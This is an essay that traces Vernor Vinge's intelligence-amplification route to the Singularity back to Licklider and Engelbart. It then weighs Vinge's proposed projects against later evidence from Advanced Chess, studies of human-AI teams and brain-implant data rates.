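# Vernor Vinge's intelligence amplification path to the Singularity and its roots in Engelbart and Licklider

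## What did Licklider and Engelbart want computers to do for human thought?

Intelligence amplification (IA) means increasing the intellectual ability of a person or group by connecting them to tools, networks or interfaces. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge presented it, alongside artificial intelligence (AI), as a way to reach the Singularity, by which he meant the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence through technology. The psychologist J.C.R. Licklider and the engineer Douglas Engelbart had proposed, with more modest aims, partnerships between people and computers about thirty years earlier, so their work is the obvious place to look for the roots of his idea.

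Around 1960, few people who needed a computer sat at one. They explained a problem to a programmer, waited, and collected a stack of printed numbers. Licklider and Engelbart wanted the user at the machine, working with it minute by minute, and many of their colleagues found this hard to take seriously. According to the Smithsonian Institution's *Interview with Douglas Engelbart* (1994), one colleague said he would not know what to do with a response that came in under twenty minutes.

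### Licklider's symbiosis

Licklider came to computers from research on hearing. He told Aspray and Norberg in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (1988) that he had a model running on an analog computer, which solved the problem thirty times a second and displayed the answer. He could turn the knobs and watch what happened. The first digital computer that his employer, Bolt Beranek and Newman, bought for him took two and a half days to run one of the same models, and made mistakes. Its replacement was good enough for people to program interactively at the console, and he used most of the hours on it himself.

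Licklider (1960) opened *Man-Computer Symbiosis* with the fig tree and the small wasp that pollinates it. The wasp's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, and no other insect pollinates the tree, so neither can do without the other. He hoped that brains and computing machines would also be coupled very tightly, but said that no such pairing yet existed. He distinguished it from two existing kinds of man-machine system. In the older kind, which the aircraft engineer J.D. North had called "mechanically extended man", the operator supplied the initiative, the direction and the criterion, and the machine only extended his arm or eye. In the large computer-centred control systems of the day, designers had set out to automate everything and kept human operators only for tasks that proved infeasible to automate, so the people were there to help the machine. Man-computer symbiosis lay somewhere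 between mechanically extended man and AI, as a close partnership of two unlike members.

Licklider divided the work between people and computers according to what each did well. People would set the goals ("at least in the early years", he added), form hypotheses, ask the questions and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable situations that no program covered. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data. It would also run simulations, plot graphs, transform data and look up information. It might make elementary evaluations of a proposed course of action where there was enough basis for formal statistical analysis. It would have a secondary role in recognising patterns and judging relevance.

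Computers of the time solved problems that were already fully formulated. Licklider wanted them to help earlier too, while a person was still working out what the question was. He also wanted them to help with thinking that had to be done quickly. He asked readers to imagine directing a battle if you formulate the problem today, spend tomorrow with a programmer, and receive twenty feet of paper covered in numbers next week.

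Licklider's evidence that there was something to gain came from studying his own work. He found no time-and-motion study of technical thinking in the literature, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during working hours. He scaled the plan back after noticing that his main activity was keeping records. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think. In one case, he had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understood speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable, and then needed a few seconds to see what they meant.

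The 85 per cent implies a limit on how much machines could increase Licklider's output, though he did not calculate it himself. Of every 100 hours of such time, 85 went to preparation and 15 to thinking. If machines removed all the preparation, the same work would take 15 hours, so his output could rise to at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7 times, its previous level. If they removed only half of it, the gain would be 1/0.575, or about 1.7 times. These figures rest on a sample of one man, who hoped he was not typical. They also assume that he would keep doing the same work, which he had reason to doubt, since clerical feasibility had determined to "an embarrassingly great extent" what he attempted. With the plotting done for him, he might have taken on other problems, whose value a ratio of hours does not measure.

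Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. One program already proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, with similar errors, and he thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the brain in most of its functions. He therefore avoided a quarrel with the AI enthusiasts by "conceding dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", and argued for the partnership only in the interim. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves before 1980. That left, say, 5 years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though the 15 "may be 10 or 500". The range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but the order is definite, with people and machines thinking together before machines think alone. He hoped that the pair would "think as no human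 brain has ever thought", but the uses he described were better science and quicker command decisions, with people still setting the goals.

### Engelbart's augmented human

Licklider had asked which parts of thinking a machine could take over. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report he wrote at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) with Air Force funding, Engelbart (1962) started from the more basic observation that hardly anybody thinks unaided. Someone with all our natural senses and intelligence, but without our background of knowledge and procedure, could not drive through traffic or request a book from a library. Our culture makes up the difference, and Engelbart sorted what it provides into four "augmentation means". Artifacts are physical objects, including those for handling symbols. Language is the way people divide the world into concepts, together with the symbols they attach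 to those concepts. Methodology covers their procedures and strategies for solving problems, and training makes them skilled enough with the other three to use them effectively.

Engelbart therefore wanted to improve the whole H-LAM/T system, his name for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. A better artifact by itself might do little if the person kept his old methods. In a shorter version, published as *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) asked readers to treat the scheme as tentative and not as a collection of factual statements.

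Engelbart saw a hierarchy of capabilities within the system. Writing a memo consists of planning, composing, producing a copy and distributing it. Each of these consists of smaller processes, down to the single pencil stroke, and writing the memo is a small part of a larger task, such as organising a committee or changing a policy. Some steps happen entirely in the person's head and some entirely in the artifact, but most steps in nontrivial work involve both.

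Engelbart's best illustration is an imaginary electric typewriter that prints each character with an invisible code in the ink and comes with a stylus that reads the code. When the writer sweeps the stylus along a line of an old draft, the machine types the line again. Copying is by itself a low-level improvement, but a writer who can copy without effort can build trial drafts by rearranging pieces of earlier ones. He can write down his first thoughts in any order, sort them later, and follow a more complex train of thought than before. He may find it worth keeping special files of material for his current work, and these files make practical some procedures that would have been too much trouble. A new high-level procedure may also make use of a lower-level ability that had gone unused.

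Engelbart also tried the reverse by fastening a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower and less precise, hurried writing had to be larger, and the arm tired. He reasoned that if this had been our only writing tool, people would have kept fewer records and worked out fewer long arguments, and our concepts would have developed differently. These broader effects are a reasonable conjecture, but the experiment only showed that the brick made handwriting harder.

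### "Intelligence amplification"

Engelbart's 1962 report includes the heading "Intelligence Amplification", the name Vinge later gave his alternative to AI. Colleagues had joked during the study that Engelbart was after an "intelligence amplifier", a term he traced to the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, citing Ashby's *Design for a Brain* and his 1956 paper "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier". Engelbart at first rejected the term because it suggested making people more intelligent, and he thought then that the only hope was a better match between the intelligence people already had and the problems they faced.

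Engelbart came to accept the term "intelligence amplification" after asking where the intelligence in a computer is. A sophisticated program can be broken down into statements in a programming language, then machine commands, hardware units, logic circuits, and finally transistors and resistors. The intelligence comes from how these layers are organised, not from any one of them, and he supposed that human intelligence arises from nerve cells in a similar way. He reasoned that organising a person's existing abilities into a further, higher level of structure would therefore amplify intelligence. The amplified intelligence would belong to the whole H-LAM/T system, and he added that the term "does not imply any attempt to increase native human intelligence".

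Engelbart nevertheless saw no reason why the system as a whole could not bring gains in intellectual effectiveness comparable to the gains in personal travel since the days of horseback and sailboat. He also thought the computer could sometimes take the lead. In a long fictional demonstration, a researcher named Joe asks his computer to help him name and define a new concept. The computer then asks him a series of questions, each depending on his last answer, and Joe remarks that it is "now in the executive seat" during that process.

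### Bootstrapping

Engelbart wrote that most people who thought about computers as aids to the intellect pictured a single improvement, in which the machine takes over a chore and the user gets more work done. The ceiling of 6.7 times derived from Licklider's record is a limit on this kind of improvement. Engelbart argued that improvements would build on one another, because better handling of symbols leads to better concepts, and a person with better concepts can organise ways of handling symbols that he could not have managed before.

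From this he drew a research strategy, bootstrapping, which is to make the quickest gains in effectiveness first and use them to make the next ones. He therefore chose to augment computer programmers first, for nine reasons, several of them matters of convenience. A programmer can work on large and realistic problems alone. His material is computer code, which is unambiguous and which a machine can process, and he can easily test his results by seeing whether the program runs. Programmers also work with computers already and would find the new methods less strange than other people would. The last reason was the most important. The people building the augmentation system would spend their days programming, so every improvement they made for programmers would speed up their own work.

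Engelbart recommended letting a group of four to six people work on making themselves better at the kind of work "that you find you have to do in your research". They should quickly build a rough version, use it, and see what was worth building properly. He had once favoured controlled experiments with specially trained subjects, but he dropped them for the first phase because he thought real progress would be obvious without sophisticated measurement. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, it would be time to bring in more science. This was a sensible way to start, but a poor way to find out whether the gains reinforced one another, as his theory required.

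### How the two men were connected

In his 1962 report, Engelbart acknowledged Licklider's paper, crediting him with having "provided the most general clear case for the modern computer" and with coining "man-computer symbiosis". He also cited a newer paper, by Licklider and a colleague, on people solving problems at a computer display. He gave far more space to Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who in 1945 had imagined the memex, a desk that would hold a person's whole library on microfilm and let him link any item to any other. Engelbart quoted the description of the memex at length and called Bush the earliest of these writers and one of the most directly stimulating.

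The dates make it very unlikely that Engelbart got the basic idea from Licklider. In Stanford's *Douglas Engelbart* (1986), an oral-history interview, he remembered finding Bush's article in 1945 in a Red Cross library in the Philippines, where the Navy had sent him as a radar technician. He told the Smithsonian Institution that within a few months of getting engaged in December 1950, he had committed his career to improving mankind's ability to deal with complex and urgent problems, and already pictured people working at computer displays. In the Stanford Oral History Project's *Douglas Engelbart* (1987), he recalled that the Air Force began to support him in about 1959, before Licklider's paper came out in March 1960. These are his own memories from decades later, but they agree with the weight he gave to Bush in 1962. Licklider could still have given him a clear statement of the case and,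 soon afterward, funding.

Engelbart's funding came from the Information Processing Techniques Office of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Department of Defense. Licklider was the office's first director, from 1962 to 1964 according to the encyclopedia entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider’s Vision for the IPTO*, notes that he emphasized time-sharing there, which meant dividing one computer's processing time among many users. Licklider had argued for it in 1960, saying that a large computer was too fast and too costly for only one person to think with. Engelbart had already met him, and by his own account was "standing at the door with this 1962 report and a proposal" when the office opened. He received ARPA funds in 1963. In the Smithsonian Institution interview, he said that Licklider had funded him "out of embarrassment", because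 they were talking about the same kind of thing.

Licklider's office funded Engelbart early and deliberately, but its conditions at first worked against his method. Engelbart told the Stanford Oral History Project that Licklider required him to run his programs on a large computer in Santa Monica, far from his own laboratory. Another contractor was converting that computer to time-sharing at Licklider's insistence, but it offered time-sharing for only a couple of hours a day and kept crashing. Bootstrapping required Engelbart's team to use its own tools every day, which it could not do under this arrangement, and a telephone link to a small computer at SRI did not solve the problem. Meanwhile, Engelbart's superiors gave the project to another manager. For the following year, Licklider offered only enough money for Engelbart and one or two others. The work continued because Robert Taylor,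 a psychologist at NASA who later moved to ARPA, arranged an extra $80,000 from NASA.

### What the laboratory had built by 1968

Once the group had its own computer, it could finally do what the report had recommended. It started with text editing and used the editor for its own memos, reports and software. At first, text was stored on punched paper tape, and after a crash the user had to reload the tapes and start again. Engelbart called the system NLS, for "on-line system". The unusual abbreviation distinguished it from an off-line version, in which a typist punched corrections on a second tape.

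Engelbart demonstrated NLS in public at the Fall Joint Computer Conference of 1968. It was an interactive system for composing and rearranging text on a display, similar to the imaginary typewriter he had described in 1962, but working. The operator pointed with a mouse, which the group had developed by about 1964, and entered commands by pressing chords on a small keyset. The demonstration caused much excitement, and Engelbart expected other people to take up the work within the next year. He was puzzled when they did not. He told the Smithsonian Institution that visitors said "Wow" as if they had watched people in a laboratory strap something to their backs and levitate, and that they found it very interesting but unrelated to their own future.

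## How did Vinge think amplified humans could bring about the Singularity?

The visitors who admired Engelbart's system in 1968 did not think it had much to do with their own future, but twenty-five years later Vinge argued that ordinary research on networks and interfaces could lead to minds greater than human. Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught in the department of mathematical sciences at San Diego State University, made the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He wrote the paper for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards.

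Vinge saw four ways the Singularity could happen. Researchers might build computers that were "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. Interfaces might become so intimate that one could reasonably call their users superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. The first three depended largely on computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates on its steady improvement. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave the same dates, with an exception for catastrophes such as nuclear war, in McCauley (2009), *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*.

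The Singularity depends on a feedback loop, which Vinge credited to the British statistician I.J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. The designer need not be a machine, however. A sufficiently amplified person or team could design a better amplifier, which would extend Engelbart's bootstrapping beyond the human level.

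The runaway depends on each round coming sooner than the last. Vinge saw "no reason why" this should not happen, but he did not show that it would. If the first round takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into twenty years, however many there are. If each round takes as long as the last because the problems get harder, progress continues without a runaway.

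Amplification also complicates Vinge's definition of the Singularity as a point where our models of the future fail, because the future may be unintelligible mainly to people who aren't amplified. When Vinge used the word on a panel at Carnegie Mellon in 1982, the roboticist Hans Moravec objected to it. Moravec agreed with the forecast but intended to "ride that curve", and expected the transition to make sense to anyone who took part. In a 2008 conversation published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge conceded that the unintelligibility might be a moot point if people became smarter along the way.

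### The case for starting with people

Vinge thought nobody could prevent the Singularity, because every advance in automation gave too great a competitive advantage, but he thought people might still influence how it began. Most people who discussed superhuman intelligence imagined an AI project. He wanted them to see network and interface research as equally profound, and he called this alternative intelligence amplification.

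Vinge started from the modest claim that whenever people get better at finding and sharing information, they have in some sense achieved an increase over natural intelligence. He thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation, even one without a network connection, could already "probably max any written intelligence test in existence". This is plausible, but the tests were designed for unaided people, and a top score shows only that the tests have no harder questions. A good library also gives its readers an increase over natural intelligence in this sense, but libraries did not bring about a Singularity. Vinge later told Marshall, in *time will tell*, that people could dispute how intimate a connection must be before it creates a new category of being.

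More boldly, Vinge thought IA was very likely "a much easier road" to superhumanity than AI alone, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He reasoned that building up from ourselves ought to be easier than first working out what we are and then making a machine that is all of that. As biological precedent, he cited the chemist A.G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to more primitive, crystalline life, and the biologist Lynn Margulis's argument that mutualism was a great driving force in evolution. Vinge called the precedent conjectural, and neither example bears on whether IA would be easier than AI.

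If the main obstacle to superhuman intelligence is organising the hardware, IA has an advantage, because a brain is already organised. In notes from 2003, published with the essay's reprint in *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2013) gave what he considered the strongest argument against the Singularity, which was that engineers might build hardware as powerful as a brain and still fail to organise the parts into anything superhuman. He proposed a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Under that law, if hardware doubled in power every two years, software would improve by the same fixed amount every two years, without runaway growth.

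The comparison also assumes that the builders of an AI must first understand the human mind. Good made a similar assumption when he wrote that the designer of an ultraintelligent machine would need to understand more about the brain, human thought, or both. But Vinge, elsewhere in his essay, imagined AI researchers surprised by their own success, protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". If that can happen, researchers can build an AI without first understanding the mind. Developers have since made capable AI systems by training large networks on data, with only a partial understanding of how people think, which removes much of the advantage Vinge claimed for IA.

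However, engineers can ignore how the brain works only while their tools stay outside it. People use a screen with their eyes and a keyboard with their hands, so a company can make monitors without understanding the visual cortex. Vinge's own list of projects includes some tools that stay outside the brain and others that connect to it directly.

### The projects

The first group of projects could be done in the computer science departments of 1993. Three of them paired a person with a machine on a single task. Vinge suggested that people help with problems normally left to machines, such as hill-climbing, in which a program looks for the best solution by repeatedly making small changes that improve the current one. Such a search can get stuck on a solution that no small change improves, even though better ones exist elsewhere, and nobody can visualise the possible solutions when there are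 many variables. He thought that good displays and controls would let a human partner contribute intuition. In art, he wanted to explicitly combine the machine's ability to generate images with a person's aesthetic sense, rather than use computers only to save labour. He praised the computer artist Karl Sims, who had published work on "interactive evolution".

The third pairing was in chess, where programs could already beat almost all human players. Vinge asked how much work had gone into helping a person use that power "to get something even better". He wanted at least some tournaments to admit human-computer teams. He expected this to help IA research as computer entrants had helped AI.

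Two of Vinge's proposals concerned how people use computers. One was to give people access to computers and networks without tying them to one spot, which he thought needed little encouragement because the commercial motive was so strong. The other was to build more symmetrical decision support systems, the software that managers and other professionals consult when weighing a choice. He found the existing systems too much like oracles and wanted the user to guide the program as much as the program informed the user.

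The last two projects joined many people together. One used groupware, software for people working in teams, which was already a popular commercial product. Vinge proposed treating the group as a "combination organism" and inventing something like rules of order to keep it focused and use each member's expertise without egos getting in the way. He did not recommend this for political meetings, where the software would enforce the power of whoever wrote the rules.

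Vinge had the highest hopes for the Internet, where progress was fastest and might "run us into the Singularity before anything else". His evidence was USENET, a worldwide system of discussion groups. He thought that the computer systems of the day would break under their own complexity if the people who ran them could not get help from its "group mind". USENET is a good example of people together solving problems that none of them could have solved alone. But that is much less than a network waking up, and Vinge did not describe how one would lead to the other.

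### Links into the brain

Vinge began his discussion of direct connections between brains and computers with artificial limbs, because engineers could already make devices that passed signals between nerves and silicon. He thought similar links into the brain might be feasible at low data rates. Surgeons might not have to choose the target neurons precisely, because patients would learn to use whatever connection resulted. Even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick items from menus.

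At the usual 8 bits per character, 100 bits per second is about 12 characters per second, or roughly 125 words per minute, which is close to the pace of ordinary speech. That rate would be wonderful for someone who cannot speak, but it would only restore an ability most people already have.

For a faster connection, Vinge looked to the optic trunk, the bundle of nerve fibres that carries signals from the eyes. He thought it could take about 1 megabit per second, 10,000 times the rate of the link for stroke patients. Using it would require knowledge of the fine-scale architecture of vision and "an enormous web of electrodes" placed with great precision. In sighted people, however, this would mostly replace one source of images with another. Adding a new connection to the brain's existing paths, Vinge wrote, would be "vastly more intractable". He doubted that putting a grid of receivers into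 an adult brain would work at all. He therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, in which the grid could perhaps be present while the brain was forming, but he expected no IA success in the first years.

These admissions weaken the claim that IA is easier. With outside tools and slow links, engineers can rely largely on the brain's existing organisation and its ability to learn. For fast links, they would need a detailed understanding of the brain, which IA was supposed to let them skip. Vinge also came to doubt how far the biological part could go. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) wrote that in this context "biological life doesn't have legs", and that networks had more room to grow on the machine side than on the human side, which would never have more than a few billion people.

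### Weak and strong superhumanity

The fast links mattered because Vinge did not think speed alone made a mind profoundly superhuman. He used the term weak superhumanity for a human-level mind that runs faster. Even such a mind would be formidable. In his example, a mind locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly would find a way out over some years of its own time. At that ratio, the prisoner gets ten years of thought in about five minutes of the masters' time.

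Strong superhumanity means a mind different in kind from ours, not just faster. Vinge asked the reader to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and to consider whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He clearly thought not, unless somebody cleverly rewired the dog first. The analogy illustrates the distinction, but it cannot establish that there is a level as far above us as we are above dogs, and Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like.

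Vinge thought a central feature of strongly superhuman entities would be their ability to communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing. Two people in conversation must put their thoughts into words, and they remain two people. With a wide enough connection, Vinge expected that pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and that a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He suggested that one might tell self from other by the bandwidth of the connection between them. A workstation can make a person quicker and better informed, but this is a gain of the weakly superhuman kind. Vinge's route from amplified people to strong superhumanity depends on links that blur the boundaries between minds.

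Greater bandwidth can be at most part of the explanation, because a megabit per second of signals is useless if the brain cannot interpret them. Vinge did not explain how a faster connection would lead to deeper understanding, but his example for Marshall describes a change in the person's own understanding. If the Singularity came through IA, you might wake up with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that seemed as obvious as balancing your cheque book had a few weeks before.

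### Did Vinge get the idea from Licklider or Engelbart?

Vinge's 1993 essay lists thirty sources, nine of them works of fiction and none by Licklider or Engelbart. He called direct links between brains and computers a long-time dream of science fiction and cited two stories, Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (1962) and his own "Bookworm, Run!" (1966). He thanked John Carroll of San Diego State and Howard Davidson of Sun Microsystems for discussing the draft with him.

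Vinge revised the essay for the magazine *Whole Earth Review* as *Technological Singularity* (1993). The notes to that version add a story by Isaac Asimov, but still include nothing by Engelbart or Licklider. Stewart Brand, who edited the issue, remarked in his introduction to the essay that he could think of no other technical paper with so many references to science fiction.

Vinge's later statements follow the same pattern. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, his notes for a conference on AI and IA, Vinge (2005) described IA as a possible "radical endpoint" of research on human-computer interfaces. That would have been a natural place to mention Engelbart, who had spoken at the same conference series the year before, but Vinge again cited the two stories. When McCauley asked him about IA and the tools he used, he talked about search engines and compared them to Murray Leinster's story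 "A Logic Named Joe". He told Marshall that his great inspirations for ideas about mind were Anderson, Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. He also distinguished predecessors from influences, adding that Leinster's story should have influenced him but "went right over my head".

The dates also suggest that Vinge began thinking about amplified minds independently, three decades before 1993. According to *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024), he wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962 as a high school senior. Engelbart's report to the Air Force dates from the same year, and a teenager is unlikely to have seen it. The story's hero is a chimpanzee whom experimenters have raised to human intelligence. Vinge later proposed a story about an amplified human, and the Lifeboat Foundation's *Author Vernor Vinge* recounts that the editor John W. Campbell turned it down.

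However, Vinge shared a good deal of vocabulary with Licklider and Engelbart. He wrote of "human/computer symbiosis" in art, which is very close to Licklider's phrase, and "Intelligence Amplification" had been a heading in Engelbart's report. But symbiosis is an ordinary word in biology, and Vinge had just cited Margulis on mutualism. "Intelligence amplification" is an obvious counterpart to "artificial intelligence", and Engelbart had traced a version of it to Ashby. The projects also overlap, since Vinge's two-way decision support resembles the dialogue Licklider wanted between a person and a machine, and Vinge's groupware resembles what Engelbart's laboratory built.

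If Vinge came across Engelbart's work, it was most likely through research on groupware. In 1988, five years before Vinge wrote about the subject, Irene Greif included Engelbart's 1963 chapter in a book of readings on computer-supported cooperative work. Vinge could easily have read it, though there is no evidence that he did.

Vinge's use of Good's paper shows why such resemblances don't prove influence. He cited it in 1993 for the intelligence explosion. Ten years later he reread it closely and found that Good had also suggested a symbiosis of people and machines as an interim step, and had even proposed human-computer chess teams. Vinge reported this as something he had just noticed. He may have read those passages long before and forgotten them, or he may have reached the same ideas independently. It is impossible to tell which, even though he certainly used the paper.

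Vinge's documented influences are I. J. Good, for the idea of runaway growth in intelligence, and science fiction, for the idea of joining minds to computers. Licklider and Engelbart probably influenced him indirectly, since he started from interactive computing and network research, which both men had helped to create. There is no evidence that they influenced him more directly.

### The difference in aim

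Vinge thought the partnership between people and computers might itself become the superhuman mind. Licklider came closer to this ambition than Engelbart did, but he saw the coupling of brains and computers as a temporary stage, and Good's symbiosis was also a step towards a superhuman machine.

Engelbart wanted something else, because he doubted that intelligence limited people's effectiveness. He had noticed the narrow connection that later interested Vinge, writing in 1962 that a person's whole effect on the world comes from what he can transmit through limited motor channels, using information received through limited sensory ones. Engelbart worked within those limits, which Vinge wanted to remove. In his 1963 chapter, Engelbart defined augmenting the intellect partly as helping a man gain comprehension "to suit his particular needs". That definition might not fit a strongly superhuman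 mind that could merge with others and divide again, because its needs might not belong to any particular person.

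## What became of the projects Vinge proposed?

Vinge's hopes for his projects rested on the claim that IA was "a much easier road" to superhumanity than AI. Three years later, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and then built graphics systems for chemists, made a stronger claim for IA. In *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II*, Brooks (1996) argued that IA > AI, meaning that at any given level of technology, a machine and a mind working together can beat a machine that imitates a mind and works alone.

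A weaker form of the inequality is true almost by definition. A person can always accept the machine's output, so the best possible team never does worse than the machine. For the team to do better, the person must have knowledge the machine lacks and recognise when it matters. Someone who overrules the machine at the wrong moments makes the team worse than the machine alone.

Even the strict inequality would not establish what Vinge wanted. Tools can make people far more capable while machines working alone still become superhuman first, as roughly happened in chess.

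### Chess

Vinge had asked for tournaments that admitted human-computer teams, and Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, helped to create them. Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in May 1997, and in June 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, under rules he called Advanced Chess, which let each player use a computer. Kasparov (2010) recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers, they drew 3–3. The computers had cancelled Kasparov's advantage in calculating tactics, so Topalov, the weaker player, gained more from them.

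The 2005 freestyle tournament, held online, let people team up with computers in any combination. Grandmasters took part with strong machines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once. Kasparov attributed their success to skill in directing the machines. He argued that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

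This is the best evidence in chess for Brooks's inequality, though it comes from one tournament. It helps Vinge's case less, because Deep Blue had beaten the world champion a year before the first Advanced Chess match, so the teams improved on machines that could already defeat the best unaided human. The amateurs' skill also lay partly in knowing which program to trust in which position, and better programs reduce the need for that skill.

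Correspondence chess has continued the experiment. Players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use chess programs, called engines. The great majority of games in recent world championship finals have been draws. If a player's judgement wins one game in a hundred and the other ninety-nine are drawn, that player scores 50.5 per cent, equivalent to an advantage of about 3.5 points on the Elo rating scale. By comparison, the best engines are hundreds of points above the best human players.

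The draws cannot prove that people add nothing, because both sides have a person as well as an engine. A proper test would match a person and an engine against the same engine alone, with equal hardware and time to think. But if good engines rarely lose from the normal starting position, even a talented partner has little room to improve the result.

### People working with AI

Chess is a narrow game with an unusually clear score. For ordinary work, the best baseline is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Testing Brooks's inequality requires this comparison, but many studies of AI at work don't test the system alone.

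On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 on Hedges' g, a scale that divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual results. They did better than people working alone, by 0.64 on the same scale. These results reflect both of Vinge's ideas. The tools made people more capable, but people usually did not make the best use of them.

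Two of the pooled experiments show how this happens. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In the other, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. People who were better at the task overall also seem to have been better at judging when to trust the AI. Across all the pooled experiments, teams tended to gain when the person was the stronger partner and to lose when the AI was.

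Results also varied by task, with teams showing a loss when they chose between given options and a gain when they created something, such as a text or an image. But only 34 of the 370 effects came from creative tasks, and the average gain there was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The experiments in that collection mostly predate capable chatbots. Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2025) tested newer systems in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when given the descriptions directly. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. Some users left out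 important symptoms, and some did not pick the right suggestion from those the model offered. Both problems arose in the conversation between person and machine, which Licklider and Vinge had wanted to improve.

A more encouraging result came from the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi, Lifshitz and colleagues (2025) assigned 776 professionals to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI produced work about as good as that of pairs without it. The AI amplified individuals' ability, but the experiment had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it does not show whether the professionals improved on what the AI would have produced.

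Models have improved a great deal since these experiments, while human ability has not. If human-AI teams continue to do worse than the AI alone where the AI is the stronger partner, Brooks's inequality will fail on more tasks, unless people get much better at judging when to defer to the AI.

### Links into the brain

Better interfaces might still have rescued the IA route. Vinge had imagined links to the brain that carried 100 bits per second for stroke patients and about a megabit per second through the optic trunk. In *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication*, Littlejohn, Cho, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a link for a woman who had lost her speech to a stroke. Electrodes on the surface of her brain recorded signals as she silently tried to speak, and software turned the signals into speech at 47.5 words per minute, from a vocabulary of 1,024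 words.

Choosing one word out of 1,024 conveys at most 10 bits, so the implant's 47.5 words per minute is at most 7.9 bits per second, and less after accounting for errors and predictable words. That is far below Vinge's 100 bits per second, but the gap is smaller in words. His figure corresponds to ordinary text at about 125 words per minute, and the implant's rate is a little over a third of that.

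Cursor control is similarly slow. In 2024 Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, reported that its first user had reached 8 bits per second by selecting squares on a grid. Paradromics, a competitor, reported more than 200 bits per second in 2025, but from sheep. The company played sequences of tones to the animals and identified the tones from activity in their auditory cortex. That rate measures how much a device can read from a brain that is receiving sound, not how fast a person can express a thought, and Vinge's megabit per second is still about 5,000 times higher.

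The human rates may be low because people decide what to do slowly, which better electrodes would not change. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2025) estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist who manages 120 words per minute strikes about 10 keys per second, and English is so predictable that each key carries only about 1 bit of information. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for speech, video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, although the senses take in roughly a billion bits per second. On their estimate, a healthy person with an implant would still send out about 10 bits per second, so they suggested that Musk could just as well use a telephone.

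Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) objected in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does to control the body. Someone who stumbles, for example, makes many rapid corrections without deliberating. This is a good objection to using the figure for the whole brain, and it matters for anyone designing a robotic arm. It gives Vinge's proposal less support, because he wanted a faster connection for thought. An implant could restore a paralysed person's fine motor control without helping anyone reason faster.

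The slow link that Vinge proposed for patients now works, though at less than half the speed he had in mind. None of these devices is nearly as fast as the link that his route to strong superhumanity required.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Vinge's example of a mind changed by IA was a person who wakes up to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis obvious. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it limits how far the prime numbers can deviate from their expected pattern. For instance, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of their number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

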